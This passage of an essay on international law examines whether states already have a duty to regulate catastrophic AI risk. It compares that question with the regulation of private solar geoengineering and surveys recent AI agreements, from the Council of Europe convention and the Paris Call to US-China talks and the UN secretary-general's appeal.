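The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly "took note" of them, according to a United Nations introduction to them, and in 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. But they build on a duty that binds states, the duty to prevent environmental harm to other countries. The commission cites a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice confirming that this duty is part of international law.

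### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Some lawyers think that governments are already breaking international law by leaving dangerous AI unregulated. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest case. It starts from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment: where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties and courts have since applied similar reasoning to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. In 2011, an international tribunal held that states sponsoring private companies to mine the deep seabed must take precautions when there are plausible signs of risk, even if the evidence of danger is insufficient.

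Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to reservoirs and waste sites near people's homes, and expects states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can also be responsible for environmental damage abroad that begins in their territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI, whether a company or a public body develops it, and that this duty covers the risk of extinction.

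The argument has several weak points, some of which they acknowledge:

- Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general rule of international law outside environmental matters, and about whether it requires governments to act or merely allows them to.
- The European Court has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to life. In 1997, it rejected a claim by neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.
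- In a case about rising seas in the Torres Strait, the Human Rights Committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away. But it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to act.
- Human rights law does not directly bind companies.
- The International Court of Justice has declined to treat precaution as a reason to reverse the burden of proof, so a state need not make developers prove that their models are safe.

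A further obstacle is that the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and does not allow individuals to bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee. The farmer therefore cannot use the bodies that developed these duties to obtain a binding order against the United States.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a related argument from the ban on genocide, which no state may ever set aside. It also argues that a state may be responsible if it fails to protect people from killers who are not its agents, probably including AI systems. The argument from genocide is weaker than the one from the right to life, because genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, and a company that caused an extinction by accident would not have had one.

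The argument from the right to life gives governments a persuasive reason to act, and a licensing law would be a natural way to do so. But a duty to reduce a danger does not determine who may accept the danger that remains. If Washington required good safety tests and then approved a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it might have met its duty of care without having acted in the Bolivian farmer's name.

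### Private companies and the climate

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with particles in the stratosphere. Fung and Gray introduce the all-affected principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire uses an enormous gun in Texas to fire sulphur into the sky. The project improves the weather in some countries and worsens storms in others. The Texas government does not care, the federal government hardly notices, and foreign governments send spies and eventually soldiers because they have no peaceful way to influence the project.

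In 2022, the American geoengineering start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico, and later sold "cooling credits" to people who wanted to offset their emissions. It had not asked the Mexican government for permission, and in January 2023 the government announced that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company continued in Nevada. American law required it to report its launches, but not to get a licence for their effect on the climate. In April 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida did so in 2025.

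The balloons were harmless because they released a tiny fraction of the sulphur dioxide that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. The eruption put about 15 million tonnes into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Mexico objected to a foreign company deciding for itself to experiment on the climate. But its ban stopped only the launches in Mexico, much as stricter rules in California had moved the testing of self-driving cars to Arizona.

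Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company with more serious ambitions, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. It has said that it would deploy the particle only if governments asked, which makes it more like a contractor than like Stephenson's billionaire. If the United States hired Stardust to cool the planet and the programme changed the monsoon, Indian farmers, unlike Americans, could not vote against the government responsible.

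International rules offer little protection from large-scale geoengineering. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow it without adequate scientific evidence and consideration of the risks, but the request was not binding and the United States is not a party. In 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal at the UN Environment Assembly for an expert group on the subject because governments could not agree. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm would suit a large cooling programme well, since its effects would be physical, but they are not binding either.

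Refusing to act on the climate can also endanger people. A low-lying country facing rising seas might want the particles released more than the United States does. The people affected would disagree, and a ban would favor some of them over others. This makes geoengineering a harder case than the invented machine, whose benefits people could do without. AI companies could make a similar argument about cures for diseases. That argument supports consulting the people who hope for the cures as well as those who fear the danger, but not letting a company decide between them.

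### What the AI agreements allow and forbid

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk. It requires each government to assess whether to ban uses of AI that the government considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and leaves the decision to that government.

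Most other agreements are declarations. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, supported a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, Sam Altman called for an international forum to establish globally accepted testing standards, according to SecurityWeek. Such a forum would inform governments about models but would not authorize or forbid any.

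The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

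The Paris Call does not authorize or forbid any model. The companies signed it as partners of the governments and were not applying for their permission. A company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate and release a dangerous model without breaking its promise. The shared alerts are still useful, because other countries cannot object to a danger they have not heard of.

The talks between the United States and China matter more, because companies in the two countries build most of the strongest models. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The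 AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). In its own account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be a definite prohibition, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. It would also restrict the two countries' armed forces, not the companies that train new models.

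A written agreement between the two governments could reduce the danger more than a declaration by all the others. But the two governments would still represent little more than a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out. This would matter a great deal if the two jointly decided that a certain risk was acceptable. It would hardly matter if they banned dangerous training, since other countries would become safer without having to accept a new risk.

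António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has come closest to stating the farmer's complaint. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that the future of AI could not be decided by a few countries or left to "the whims of a few ...". The columnist who quoted him in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* went further and proposed a public vote on such technologies, but admitted having no idea what to put on the ballot paper.

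On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His appeal binds none of the UN's 193 member states, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not restrict frontier AI without the agreement of the two governments whose companies the restrictions would mainly affect.
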